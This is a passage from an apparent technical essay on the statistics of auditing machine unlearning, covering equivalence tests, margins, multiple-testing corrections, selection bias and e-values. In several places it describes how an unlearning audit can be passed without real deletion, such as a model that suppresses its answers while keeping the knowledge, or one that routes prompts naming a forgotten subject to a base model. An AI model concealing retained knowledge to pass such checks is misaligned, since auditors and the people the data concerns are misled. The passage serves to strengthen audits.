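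Published scores show the same effect. *Nullify* (2026) reports a forget quality of 0.96 on the 200-question set and 0.58 on the 400-question set. These p-values correspond to D of about 0.05 and 0.055, respectively. With 200 questions, a D of 0.055 would have given a score of 0.92, so most of the drop from 0.96 to 0.58 comes from the number of questions. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) notes that forget quality measures how detectable a difference is, not how large it is. Every method in that paper's comparison scored worse on 200 questions than on 40.

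*DP2Unlearning* (2025) defends the 0.05 p-value threshold as a way to avoid being too sensitive to minor shifts. But a p-value threshold can't keep the tolerated shift constant, because that shift shrinks as the auditor adds questions.

A model can still fail the test when the sample is small. When Maini and colleagues tried four simple unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B, forget quality never rose above 0.01 with 40 questions, because the differences were so large. A low forget quality is good evidence that the two models differ, but it is a mistake to treat a high one as evidence that they don't.

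Maini and colleagues warn that a model that outputs gibberish can also score well on forget quality, since it may give right and wrong answers similar probabilities. They therefore report general usefulness separately. *Temper-Then-Tilt* tested one unlearning method whose forget quality was between 0.39 and 0.63 on the 200-question set, while its usefulness score was zero in all five runs. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality also depends heavily on whether the auditor scores the original wording of the right answer or a paraphrase.

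### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test presumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, often shortened to TOST. Drug regulators have long relied on it to check that a generic drug acts like the original. For the invented audit, it works as follows:

1. **Set the margin before seeing the scores.** Suppose the auditor chooses 5 percentage points.
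2. **Test whether the unlearned model could be much better.** The null hypothesis is that its true accuracy is at least 5 points above the never-trained model's.
3. **Test whether it could be much worse.** The null hypothesis is that its true accuracy is at least 5 points below.
4. **Conclude that the models are equivalent only if both tests reject at the 5% level.**

The observed gap is 4 points, and the models disagreed on 26% of the questions, so the standard error is √((0.26 − 0.04²) ÷ 400), or about 2.5 points. The gap is 9 points above the lower limit of −5, or about 3.5 standard errors, so the auditor can rule out that the unlearned model is worse by 5 points or more (p = 0.0002). But the gap is only 1 point below the upper limit of 5, or 0.4 standard errors, so the auditor can't rule out that the unlearned model is better by 5 points or more (p = 0.35), and the models fail the equivalence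 test.

A 90% confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. The models count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5 points, and this one runs from about −0.2 to 8.2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end corresponds to one of the two tests, run at the 5% level. The auditor doesn't need a stricter cut-off for running two tests, because both must reject for the models to count as equivalent.

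The negative limit matters because an unusually low score can be a sign of suppression or damage. A model that does worse than a never-trained one hasn't shown any recovery, but an auditor who certifies absence should rule out these problems as well.

### Three verdicts

The interval leads to one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | 90% interval for the gap | Example with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
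| Absence within the margin | Entirely between −5 and 5 | −2 to 3 |
| Recovery | Entirely above 0, and reaching 5 or more | 2 to 9 |
| Inconclusive | Anything else | −0.2 to 8.2 |

The invented audit is inconclusive. The interval includes zero, so the auditor hasn't shown a recovery, and it extends beyond 5, so the auditor hasn't shown absence either.

An interval from 1 to 4 points would show a real difference, but the verdict would be absence because the auditor agreed in advance to treat a difference that small as none. The verdict can therefore depend on the size of the audit. If the gap stayed at 4 points, an auditor would report recovery with 1,600 questions (1.9 to 6.1 points) but absence with 10,000 (3.2 to 4.8 points). Both intervals exclude zero, but only the larger audit shows that the excess is below the margin. An auditor who finds this unacceptable can require the whole interval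 to lie above the margin before reporting recovery, but more results will then be inconclusive. The margin was too wide if even a 4-point excess would be worrying.

An inconclusive verdict is likely unless the audit is large. With 400 questions, the auditor could declare absence only if the two models' totals were within three correct answers of each other. Even if their true accuracies were identical, this would happen only about a quarter of the time. The table shows how many questions would give an 80% chance of showing absence in that case, if the models disagreed as often as they do in the audit:

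| Margin | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 220 |
| 5 points | 890 |
| 2 points | 5,600 |
| 1 point | 22,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions.

The comparison also has to be with the right model. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, used TOST to compare three versions of one unlearning method. One updated the weights that seemed most relevant to the forgotten class of images, one updated randomly chosen weights, and one updated all the weights. With a margin of 5 points, the three were equivalent on CIFAR-10 in how well the forgotten class could still be recognised from the network's internal representations. But all three were about 52 points above a retrained model, so the test showed that the choice of weights hardly mattered and did not show that any version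 had removed the class.

### A margin based on harm

Even the properly retrained models of Ribero and colleagues failed a test of exact equality, so the margin can't be zero, and the auditor has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

The most direct way to choose the margin is to ask how much recovered knowledge would do harm. In the invented audit, a 5-point margin is 20 extra correct answers out of 400. The never-trained model gets 32% right, so each fact that the unlearned model knows outright adds 0.68 correct answers on average. The margin therefore allows about 29 recovered facts. That might be acceptable for plot details from a novel but far too many for home addresses, which the auditor should test one by one.

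For dangerous technical knowledge, the link between test scores and harm is less clear. A few points on a multiple-choice test might make no practical difference, or they might reflect knowledge of the one step that someone was missing. To set a margin, the auditor would need evidence about what people can do with models at different scores. Without it, the margin is partly a guess, but stating that guess in advance is still better than letting the sample size determine how small a difference counts as absence.

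An auditor can also derive a margin from a formal promise. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) does this for (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, starting from the average error that retrained models make on the deleted data. The same reasoning works for accuracy. If never-trained models average Φ, then unlearned models that keep the promise can average at most

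e^ε · Φ + δ.

With Φ = 32% and δ = 0, a promise of ε = 0.1 allows an average of up to 35.4%, 3.4 points above Φ. But ε = 0.69 allows up to 64%, not far below the original model's 72%, so a promise that sounds strict can let most of the knowledge remain. If the true averages were 36% and 32%, the developer could not have kept any promise with δ = 0 and ε below 0.12.

### A margin based on retraining noise

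Two models that were never trained on the data to be forgotten can still differ because their training used different random draws. The size of this retraining noise is another possible margin, since it seems unfair to require an unlearned model to be closer to one of these models than the other is.

Yang and Yeung measured the noise in their tests with nonsense facts. They picked one setup from each of five families of small language models, built the never-trained model three times, and compared the probabilities that the builds gave to the correct answers. The 90th percentile of the per-fact differences ranged from 0.82 nats (a factor of 2.3 in probability) to 2.92 nats (a factor of about 19) across the families, with a median of 0.93 nats. A single margin for all models would therefore have been too strict for some families or too lenient for others.

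They used the median, 0.93 nats, as the margin for checking whether unlearned models that pass their rank test are equivalent to the never-taught level. The rank test rejects a model if it performs better on the forgotten facts than on facts it was never taught. Of 820 unlearned models, 322 passed, but only 28.0% of those were equivalent under TOST (95% confidence interval 22.6% to 34.0%). The typical gap among the 322 was 1.93 nats, about twice the margin. Passing the rank test was therefore not proof of absence for most of these models, though some may have failed TOST only because the number of facts was small.

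Their first certificate also shows the risk of setting a limit without measuring the noise or the starting level. It required a model to pass the rank test, to score within 0.5 nats on the retained facts, and to end up within 0.5 nats of the original model after relearning the forget set. Only 3 of the 820 unlearned models qualified, but this is weak evidence that unlearning fails, because the retrained model qualified in only 1 of 45 cases. Even the original model, which had been trained on the retained facts, met the limit for those facts in only 4 of those cases, because the small models had never learned them well enough.

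Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed limits with margins around the scores of the retrained and original models, based on each family's noise. With these margins, 38 unlearned models qualified, in 15 of the 45 cases. But 29 of the 38 came from the family with the noisiest training, which had the widest margin. When they applied the narrowest margin, 0.82 nats, to every family, only 4 models qualified.

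Margins based on noise have a serious problem. They give a more lenient test to a developer whose training process gives erratic results, even though erratic results don't reduce the harm from leftover knowledge. The noise estimates are also uncertain, since each comes from only three builds. It seems better to base the margin on harm and use the noise to work out how many models the audit needs. If the noise is larger than the harm margin, the auditor should average over several never-trained models instead of widening the margin.

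Even a well-chosen margin applies only to what the auditor measures. Yang and Yeung found that a model that keeps its knowledge but suppresses its answers can sometimes pass tests based only on outputs, including the equivalence check.

### Changes that delete nothing

Besides checking the chance level, Gulati and Wunder measured noise in a different way. They tracked how badly models predicted the forget set and expressed each change as a fraction of the change caused by exact retraining, so a value of 1 means the two changes were equal. They added two controls without deleting any data. In one, they repeated the original training on the same data with new random draws. In the other, they gave the trained model a routine update on 200 fresh records. They also gave the retrained model the same update.

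| What they did | Did it remove the forget set? | Scientific abstracts | Book excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the training | No | 0.001 ± 0.014 | −0.008 ± 0.018 |
| Routine update | No | 0.132 ± 0.009 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |
| Exact retraining | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Exact retraining, then the update | Yes | 0.911 ± 0.007 | 0.947 ± 0.006 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over three runs. Repeating the training hardly changed the result, so random variation between runs can't explain the effect of retraining. The noise is much smaller than in Yang and Yeung's tests, probably in large part because Gulati and Wunder averaged over a forget set of 200 records, while Yang and Yeung looked at individual facts. An auditor certifying individual facts should therefore expect much more noise than one certifying an average.

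The routine update had a larger effect than the random draws, moving the model up to 13% of the way towards a retrained one without removing any data. An auditor who saw a shift of this size after an alleged deletion could not tell it apart from a routine update. The update also moved the retrained model, so a never-trained model is a fair comparison only if it has gone through the same later updates as the model under audit.

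These controls could help set a margin. In the invented audit, the original and never-trained models differ by 40 points, and thirteen percent of that is about 5 points. If accuracy behaved like the error in these experiments, a margin narrower than 5 points might fail a model only because of routine maintenance. That would be a reason to match the updates rather than widen the margin and tolerate more leftover knowledge.

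### Questions, recovery attempts and training runs

The confidence interval for the invented audit accounts only for chance in the choice of the 400 questions. The gap might also change with a second recovery attempt on the same model, using the training examples in another order, or with a new never-trained model built from different random draws. Enlarging the sample of questions, recovery attempts or never-trained models does not reduce the uncertainty from the other two.

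The choice of random seed can change whether a method passes. *Temper-Then-Tilt* reports forget quality for five seeds per method on the 200-question set. One method, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know, ranged from 0.22 to 0.92. Another scored above 0.05 with four seeds and 0.016 with the fifth, so it would have passed or failed depending on which seed the auditor used.

*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) separates two of these sources. Researchers commonly train one original model and then run the unlearning several times from it, often 3, 5 or 10 times. Suppose they instead train I original models and run the unlearning J times from each. If the runs are independent, the variance of the average score is

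(variance between training runs ÷ I) + (variance between unlearning runs ÷ (I · J)).

Raising J shrinks only the second term. Suppose the scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points between training runs and 1 point between unlearning runs. Ten unlearning runs from one trained model give an average with a standard error of 3.0 points. Ten runs split evenly across five trained models give a standard error of 1.4 points. The auditor can add recovery attempts to the formula as a further level below the unlearning runs.

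Now suppose that both kinds of model in the invented audit vary by 3 points from one training run to the next. The interval of −0.2 to 8.2 would have to widen to about −4 to 12 to estimate the average gap between unlearned and never-trained models. With unlimited questions, it would still run from −3 to 11, which is inconclusive. Even if the true average gap were zero and the number of questions unlimited, the auditor would need at least seven models of each kind to have an 80% chance of showing absence within 5 points.

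If the verdict concerns only the one unlearned model that a developer plans to release, the auditor doesn't need to repeat the unlearning. The auditor still needs several never-trained models, because a single one may happen to score unusually high or low. It would also be wise to repeat the recovery attempt on the model to be released.

Training several comparison models may be impractical for large language models. Maini and colleagues chose forget quality partly because it needs only one model that was never trained on the data to be forgotten. They rejected a method from an earlier competition as infeasible for language models because it required more than 500 copies. The computation required is a good reason to use one comparison model, but it doesn't make the result more certain. An auditor with one comparison model can report a verdict about that model and the unlearned one, and say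 that the retraining noise is unknown.

A few runs are better than one, but they leave a wide interval. With three runs, a 90% interval for an average extends 1.7 standard deviations to each side, compared with 0.6 for ten runs. Gulati and Wunder say their three runs don't support a claim of statistical equivalence. They judge each run separately, and a method passes if all three runs pass, fails if all three fail, and is otherwise inconclusive. This rule is sensible for so few runs, since a good run can't make up for a bad one, but it gives no error rate.

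Pooling repeated runs can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In *K-Bench*, Yu and colleagues combine three runs of 200 questions into 600 paired observations for a single test. If the runs use the same questions, the answers are unlikely to be independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between the results for the same question in different runs, the 600 observations would carry only as much information as about 300 independent ones. Habbati and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the runs first, so each class of images counts as one observation.

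### When an audit could not have found anything

In *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, Ye (2026) studied models that forecast which stocks in the S&P 500 index would be most volatile over the next five days. Retraining one took between 3 and 18 minutes, so Ye could retrain them many times. Ye compared models trained on five years of data with models retrained without one of those years. The main comparison covered 100 combinations of model design, deleted year and training period, with ten models of each kind per combination.

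The measure was the audit separation:

d′ = (average error of the retrained models − average error of the original models) ÷ standard deviation between models of the same kind.

Both errors concern the deleted year. If d′ is 2 and the scores follow normal distributions, an auditor who sets the cut-off halfway between the two averages will misclassify about 16% of individual models. If d′ is 0, the auditor can do no better than chance.

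The separation ranged from −0.4 to 14.0, and 17% of the combinations fell below 2. It was large when the models had memorised a lot about the deleted year, as with 2020, when the COVID crisis made markets unusually volatile, but small for some calmer years, which the models had hardly memorised. In those cases, models trained with and without the year made almost the same errors, so an unlearned model could pass an equivalence test even if the developer had deleted nothing.

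An auditor should run the original model through the same test before declaring the knowledge absent. If the original also counts as equivalent to the never-trained model, the test can't detect a failure to unlearn. In the invented audit, the original doesn't count as equivalent, because it scores 40 points above the never-trained model after the recovery attempt.

Ye also shows that a large number of observations can be misleading. Each trading day provides about 480 forecasts, one per stock, but they all depend on the same market, and forecasts for neighbouring days overlap. Treating them as independent inflated the test statistic by a median factor of 1.9, equivalent to claiming 3.6 times the actual amount of data. After correcting for this, Ye still had to account for variation between training runs, which more forecasts from the same models could not reduce.

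## Corrections for many attempts and many metrics

The invented audit has so far involved one recovery attempt, but a serious auditor would try more. Suppose the auditor makes twenty attempts on the unlearned model, with different training data, learning rates and prompts. The auditor scores each one in three ways: by the letter to which the model gives the highest probability, by the letter it writes, and by the option whose full text it rates most probable. This makes 60 tests on the same 400 questions. If the model is only guessing, each test has about a 5% chance of showing a recovery anyway. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false finding is

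1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

On average, three of the 60 tests would falsely show recovery. An auditor who reported only the best result could make it look as if unlearning had clearly failed when the model was only guessing.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false finding in a set of tests. It is lower when the tests overlap. If the three metrics always agreed, there would be only twenty different tests, and the rate would be 64%.

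### Bonferroni's correction

Bonferroni's correction, the simplest remedy, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With 60 tests and a 5% cut-off, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 5% ÷ 60, or about 0.083%. The probability of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the tests' individual false-positive probabilities, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5%.

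In the invented audit, the correction raises the bar against chance from 115 correct answers to 129, or 32.25%. The unlearned model's 144 still clears it easily. The never-trained model's 128 now falls one short, but that is a coincidence, because the correction accounts for luck and doesn't fix a wrong chance level. If never-trained models have a true accuracy of 32% after an attempt, such a model will reach 129 almost half the time.

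The correction has a larger effect on the comparison with the never-trained model. Exactly one of the two models was right on 104 questions, and without the correction, the unlearned model had to be the correct one on at least 61 of them for a significant result. With 60 tests, the threshold rises to 69, which is a lead of 34 questions, or 8.5 percentage points. The test would then miss a true gap of 4 points about 95% of the time. To detect that gap with 80% power, the auditor would need about 2,600 questions, compared with 1,000 without the correction.

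All 60 tests use the same questions, so their results are related, but the correction is still valid. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) notes, for a similar problem, that the guarantee holds regardless of the dependence between the estimates. The correction can be stricter than necessary, though usually not by much. If the three metrics always agreed, the auditor could correct for 20 tests instead of 60, and the bar would be 126 instead of 129.

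For the comparison between two models, the auditor can work out a cut-off that takes the overlap into account:

1. Run all 60 tests on both models and note the largest excess.
2. Toss a coin for each question. On heads, swap the two models' results on that question in all 60 tests.
3. Note the largest excess in the shuffled results.
4. Repeat the shuffling thousands of times. The real excess counts as a recovery if it is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones.

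If the tests largely duplicate one another, this cut-off will be close to the one for a single test.

### The Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg procedures

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's correction and never finds less. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, gives the exact rule. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with

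α ÷ (m − k + 1),

where α is the family-wise error rate that the researcher will accept. Each p-value within its limit counts as a finding, until one exceeds its limit. That one and all larger ones don't count.

The limit can rise after each rejection because fewer hypotheses remain to be tested. Suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of these, it has rejected at most m − m₀ others, so the limit is at most α ÷ m₀. The probability that any of the m₀ p-values falls below that limit is at most α.

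The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure compares the k-th p-value with k · α ÷ m. It looks for the largest p-value within its limit and counts that one and all smaller ones as findings. The table applies the three rules to five invented attempts:

| Attempt | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
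| C | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Findings** | | A | A and B | A, B, C and D |

Attempt C exceeds its own Benjamini-Hochberg limit but still counts, because attempt D is within its limit.

Benjamini-Hochberg can produce more findings than Holm's procedure, but its guarantee is weaker. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings, so an auditor who uses it to report four recoveries accepts that one of them may well be false. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in certain ways, while Holm's procedure has no such condition.

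*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared the rules on datasets with planted effects. Holm flagged almost the same cases as Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of its flags were correct. Benjamini-Hochberg also becomes lenient when most of the effects are real. If 50 of 60 attempts had clearly succeeded, the limit for the next p-value would be 4.25%, close to the uncorrected 5%. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applied Benjamini-Hochberg to 30 main results, all of which survived, and calls it a weak sieve when so many p-values are small.

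If no attempt recovered anything, every finding is false, so controlling the false discovery rate at 5% also keeps the chance of any finding at or below 5%. An auditor who wants to say only that at least one attempt worked can use either procedure. The choice matters when the auditor names the attempts that worked. Holm seems better for a public accusation about a particular attempt, and Benjamini-Hochberg for choosing which attempts to investigate further.

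### Which tests belong together

An auditor also has to decide which tests to correct as one family. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests by the claim they support. Its main claim rests on sixteen tests, seven of which were significant before correction. Six remained significant after Holm's procedure, and the seventh was a control that should have shown no effect. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of safety filters, argues against one correction for a whole paper, because pooling tests of unrelated questions hides real effects.

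In an unlearning audit, all attempts and metrics that could lead to the verdict "the knowledge came back" belong in one family. Tests of damage to the retain set concern a different question and can form a separate family.

Yu and colleagues organised K-Bench this way in September 2026. Their benchmark tests unlearning in agents, which are language models that can look things up and use tools. They fixed the protocol before running the evaluation:

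- **Score.** A question counts as leaked if the secret appears in any of six places, including the agent's reasoning, its tool results and its final answer.
- **Test.** A two-sided McNemar test compares the same questions with and without the unlearning method.
- **Sample.** Three runs of 200 questions give 600 paired observations per combination of method and setting on the main model. Most tests on the other models, and the survey of published methods, use 200.
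- **Correction.** Benjamini-Hochberg applies at 5%, separately to the forget-set tests and the retain-set tests.
- **Power.** With 600 observations, the test should detect a 30% relative drop in leakage more than 95% of the time, if paired results have a correlation of 0.7.

Combining the six places into one score avoids running six tests per method and stops anyone from choosing the most convenient place afterwards. To check how much that choice would matter, Yu and colleagues compared verdicts based on the final answer alone with verdicts based on all six places. The verdicts differed in 14 of 57 cases.

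The null hypothesis in the forget-set tests is that the method makes no difference to leakage. Correction therefore makes it harder for a developer to claim success, whereas in the invented audit it makes it harder for the auditor to claim a recovery. Yu and colleagues also require leakage to fall by at least half. In one setting, adding random noise to a model's internal activity reduced leakage from 60.2% to 56.8%, which they recorded as a failure even though the reduction was significant after correction (p = 0.02).

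On the retain set, the same null hypothesis helps the developer, because correction makes damage harder to establish. Yu and colleagues guard against this with a fixed tolerance: a method does not count as forgetting selectively if it changes the retain-set rate by 5 points or more, whatever the p-value.

### Verdicts that need every test to pass

To conclude that at least one attempt recovered knowledge, the auditor needs to correct for the number of attempts, because each one adds another chance of a false finding. The auditor needs no correction to conclude that every listed attempt left the model within the equivalence margin. If the unlearned model is really outside the margin after the seventh of twenty attempts, the auditor can certify it by mistake only if that attempt falsely passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other nineteen attempts to pass as well cannot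 make this mistake more likely. Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle, and the two one-sided tests for equivalence also rely on it.

Requiring all twenty equivalence tests to pass lowers statistical power. Suppose the model matches a never-trained one after every attempt, and each test has an 80% chance of showing this. If the tests were independent, all twenty would pass only about 1% of the time. For an 80% chance that all twenty pass, each would need a power of 98.9%. With a margin of 5 points, that takes about 1,800 questions instead of 890. Tests on the same questions tend to pass or fail together, so the actual loss of power would be smaller.

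The retrained model met the three conditions of Yang and Yeung's first certificate in 43, 11 and 7 of 45 cases, respectively, but met all three together in only one. Misplaced thresholds partly explain this, but a developer who must meet a long list of conditions should expect some failures even if the unlearning was perfect.

No correction can extend either verdict to attempts that the auditor didn't make. Yang and Yeung built a model that sends every prompt naming a forgotten subject to the base model, which never learned the facts, and all other prompts to the original model. Their rank test accepted it in 10 of 45 cases, although the original model still had all its knowledge. A question that described the subject without naming it would have reached that knowledge.

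In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use a different null hypothesis for each of an audit's two verdicts, fail and pass. The null for a fail is that the system has no weak spot, meaning no sizeable group of inputs on which it performs below a threshold. The null for a pass is that this auditor's strategy will eventually find a weak spot. Rejecting this second null means only that the system passed this audit. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that a pass also rules out weak spots if the strategy is sure to find any that exist, given enough time. In their simulations, systems with a planted weak spot often passed audits that used a weak strategy fixed in advance. An audit may likewise miss weak spots if its twenty attempts are all minor variations of one prompt.

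### Selection of the best run

Many auditors run dozens of tests without listing them as tests. An auditor may save the model after every pass through the training data and report the best score, try several learning rates and keep the most successful one, or rewrite a prompt until it works. The report contains one attempt and one p-value, although the auditor chose that attempt for its score.

Deeb and Roger, for example, took the best of six epochs in each run, averaged these results over two runs with different held-out facts, and kept the best of six learning rates. They therefore selected each reported number from 36 combinations of learning rate and epoch.

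In their check on the invented birthdays, a never-trained model scored 31.2% at best. Suppose that they used the full search in this check, and that the model was guessing with a true accuracy of 25%. Each run has 157 questions, so one score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If all the scores were independent, selection alone would have the following effect:

| What the search selects | Average reported score of a guesser |
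|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0% |
| The best of six learning rates | 28.1% |
| The best of six epochs | 29.4% |
| The best epoch, then the best learning rate | 31.4% |

Selection could explain the entire excess over 25%. But the scores weren't independent, because the questions were the same and a model changes only gradually from one epoch to the next. If any two scores from the same run had a correlation of 0.5, the average reported score would be about 29.5%, and a guesser would reach 31.2% or more roughly one time in five. Selection would still account for most of the 6.2 points, so the birthdays may have leaked nothing.

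Selection adds only a few points, so it doesn't undermine Deeb and Roger's main result, where the recoveries were far larger. It matters much more for small recoveries, such as the 4-point excess in the invented audit. A search over six epochs with 157 questions can produce an effect of about that size.

Privacy researchers have measured how this kind of selection affects published results. Their audits use membership inference attacks to find a lower bound on ε, which here limits the influence of a single record. The auditor chooses a threshold score above which a record counts as part of the training data. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) found that many auditors try several thresholds on the same data and report the highest bound. Dorseuil and colleagues recomputed earlier audits and found that the uncorrected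 bounds exceeded the true theoretical limit up to four times more often than the stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% lower.

Dorseuil and colleagues suggest that nobody noticed because most attacks are weak, so even an inflated bound usually stays below the limit. The same problem could go unnoticed in unlearning audits. If most unlearning methods leave a lot of knowledge behind, an auditor with a careless procedure will usually be right, and will be wrong mainly when a method works.

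### Selecting on some facts and confirming on others

An auditor can search freely and still get a valid p-value by using separate facts for the final test. In the invented audit, the auditor could randomly split the 400 held-out facts into two halves, compare all 60 combinations of attempt and metric on the first half, and then test the best one once on the second. With 200 questions, the threshold is 61 correct answers, or 30.5%, compared with 32.25% for Bonferroni on all 400.

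Splitting the questions allows a lower threshold, but the auditor may pick the wrong attempt from the first half, and the final estimate uses only half the questions. Questions about the same person or event should go into the same half. Otherwise the auditor may select an attempt because it happened to recover a few people's details, and then confirm it on other questions about those people.

Dorseuil and colleagues describe a variant that wastes less data. The auditor divides the data into five parts, selects a threshold on one part and computes the bound on the other four. The auditor repeats this until each part has been used once for selection, then reports the best result at a significance cut-off divided by five. This corrects for five tests, regardless of how many thresholds the auditor tried.

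The number of candidates largely determines which method is better. *Shift-aware score transport* considers only four candidates, so Bonferroni lowers its bounds only slightly. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that the correction often leaves a negligible bound when the search is longer. It also warns that many audits select and evaluate a test on the same models without correction.

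The other remedy is to run the same search on a comparison model, as Lee and colleagues did with learning rates. This removes the bias on average, but the ordinary McNemar test isn't designed to compare two results that were each selected as the best of a search.

A cleaner test compares the unlearned model with several never-trained models. The auditor runs the same search on every model, with all twenty attempts and three metrics, and records only each model's best score. If the unlearned model does no better than the never-trained models, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 19 never-trained models, it would then come first one time in 20, so first place gives a p-value of 5%. The whole search counts as one test and needs no further correction. This would take an enormous amount of compute for large language models, but it is practical for small ones and accounts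 for both selection and retraining noise.

### How many facts a rank test needs

A test on very few facts may be unable to reach significance after correction, however well the model knows them. Yang and Yeung showed this for their rank test, which checks whether the model knows m forgotten facts better than n facts that no model has learned.

Under the null hypothesis, every arrangement of the m forgotten facts among the m + n places in the ranking is equally likely. There are C(m + n, m) arrangements, and the most extreme one has all the forgotten facts at the best-known end. The smallest possible p-value is therefore

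1 ÷ C(m + n, m).

Yang and Yeung tested K unlearned models together with Holm's procedure. It can reject the first hypothesis only if the smallest p-value is at most α ÷ K, so the test can't reject anything unless

C(m + n, m) ≥ K ÷ α.

They had up to 20 unlearned models in each group, which at α = 0.05 requires at least 400 arrangements.

| Forgotten facts | New facts | Arrangements | Smallest p-value | Models rejected |
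|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0 of 820 |
| 4 | 16 | 4,845 | 0.0002 | 498 of 820 |

With four new facts, the test could have found residual knowledge in one model tested alone. But when Holm's procedure was applied across 20 models, the test was certain to pass all of them, even any that still knew every fact perfectly. An auditor who didn't check the bound could have reported 820 successful cases of unlearning.

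With four forgotten facts, eight new ones would have been enough, since they allow 495 arrangements. Yang and Yeung point out that new facts are easy to add, because the auditor only has to ask the model about them. Adding forgotten facts would mean teaching and unlearning more material, which changes the experiment. Meeting the bound makes a rejection possible, but the test may still miss a model that knows the facts slightly.

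The bound applies to Bonferroni and Holm. Benjamini-Hochberg could have rejected the null hypothesis for some models even with four new facts, provided at least six of the 20 had the smallest possible p-value, because the limit for the sixth is 0.015. Other tests have similar minimums. In McNemar's test, if only one of the two models answers correctly on D questions, and it is the unlearned model every time, the one-sided p-value is 1 ÷ 2^D. D must be at least 11 for the result to remain significant after Bonferroni's correction for 60 tests.

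### Stopping at the first success

Auditors often stop once an attempt works. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false positive rate, an auditor who keeps testing a model that is only guessing has more than a 50% chance of a false success by the fourteenth attempt. The report may then mention only one or a few of the attempts.

If the auditor sets a maximum of 60 tests in advance, Bonferroni's correction for 60 remains valid even if the auditor stops after succeeding on the first attempt. Without a maximum, the auditor can allow a 2.5% chance of a false positive on the first test and halve it for each later test, so the total never exceeds 5%. The number of correct answers required rises quickly, reaching 136 by the tenth test, so the auditor should start with the attempts most likely to work.

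An auditor may also check the p-value after every few answers and stop asking questions as soon as it falls below 5%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues note that with continuous checking, the p-value is certain to fall below 5% eventually, even if the null hypothesis is true.

E-values avoid the problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null is true. Suppose the auditor starts with 1 unit and bets, before seeing any answers, that the unlearned model's accuracy is 35% rather than 25%. Each correct answer multiplies the stake by 0.35 ÷ 0.25 = 1.4, and each wrong one by 0.65 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.87. For a model that guesses, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

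0.25 × 1.4 + 0.75 × 0.867 = 1.

By Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses for systems under continuous monitoring, the probability that a stake that starts at 1 in a fair game ever reaches c is at most 1 ÷ c. The auditor can therefore stop whenever the stake reaches 20 and report a finding with a false positive rate of at most 5%.

With 144 right answers and 256 wrong ones, the stake ends at about 136,000. If the model's true accuracy is 36%, the stake should reach 20 after roughly 100 questions, so the auditor could have stopped much earlier. Because the test allows early stopping, an auditor who uses all 400 questions needs 126 correct answers for a final stake of 20, compared with 115 in the ordinary test.

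*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that e-values from successive rounds can be multiplied. In a recovery audit, multiplying them requires new questions for each attempt, because an auditor who has seen which questions the model gets right can place bets that are no longer fair. If all attempts share the same questions, the auditor can average the e-values with weights fixed in advance. With equal weights, the average over 60 attempts would still reach 20 if one attempt had an e-value of 1,200 and the other 59 had zero.

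An auditor who has committed to twenty attempts can report a recovery after one convincing attempt, but has to finish all twenty before reporting that none of them worked. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that an auditor can't validly declare a pass before completing the promised search effort. Until then, any valid test is no more likely to pass a sound system than an unsound one.

### Whether strict correction favours the developer

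If the audit presumes that the knowledge is absent, every correction makes a recovery harder to establish. A developer could exploit this by asking for hundreds of weak attempts to be included. Going from 60 tests to 1,000 raises the threshold for beating chance from 129 to 136. Small excesses over a never-trained model are affected more, since even with 60 tests the audit has only about a 5% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points. This is a serious objection when the knowledge is dangerous, because a missed recovery may do much more harm than a false alarm.

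Without a correction, an auditor who runs 60 tests will accuse almost every developer, including those who retrained from scratch. The auditor can instead divide the 5% false-positive rate unequally among the tests. If the strongest attempt, named in advance, gets 2.5%, its threshold is 118 correct answers. The other 59 tests share the remaining 2.5%, and their threshold is 131. Adding weak attempts then no longer protects the developer by raising the threshold for the strongest one.

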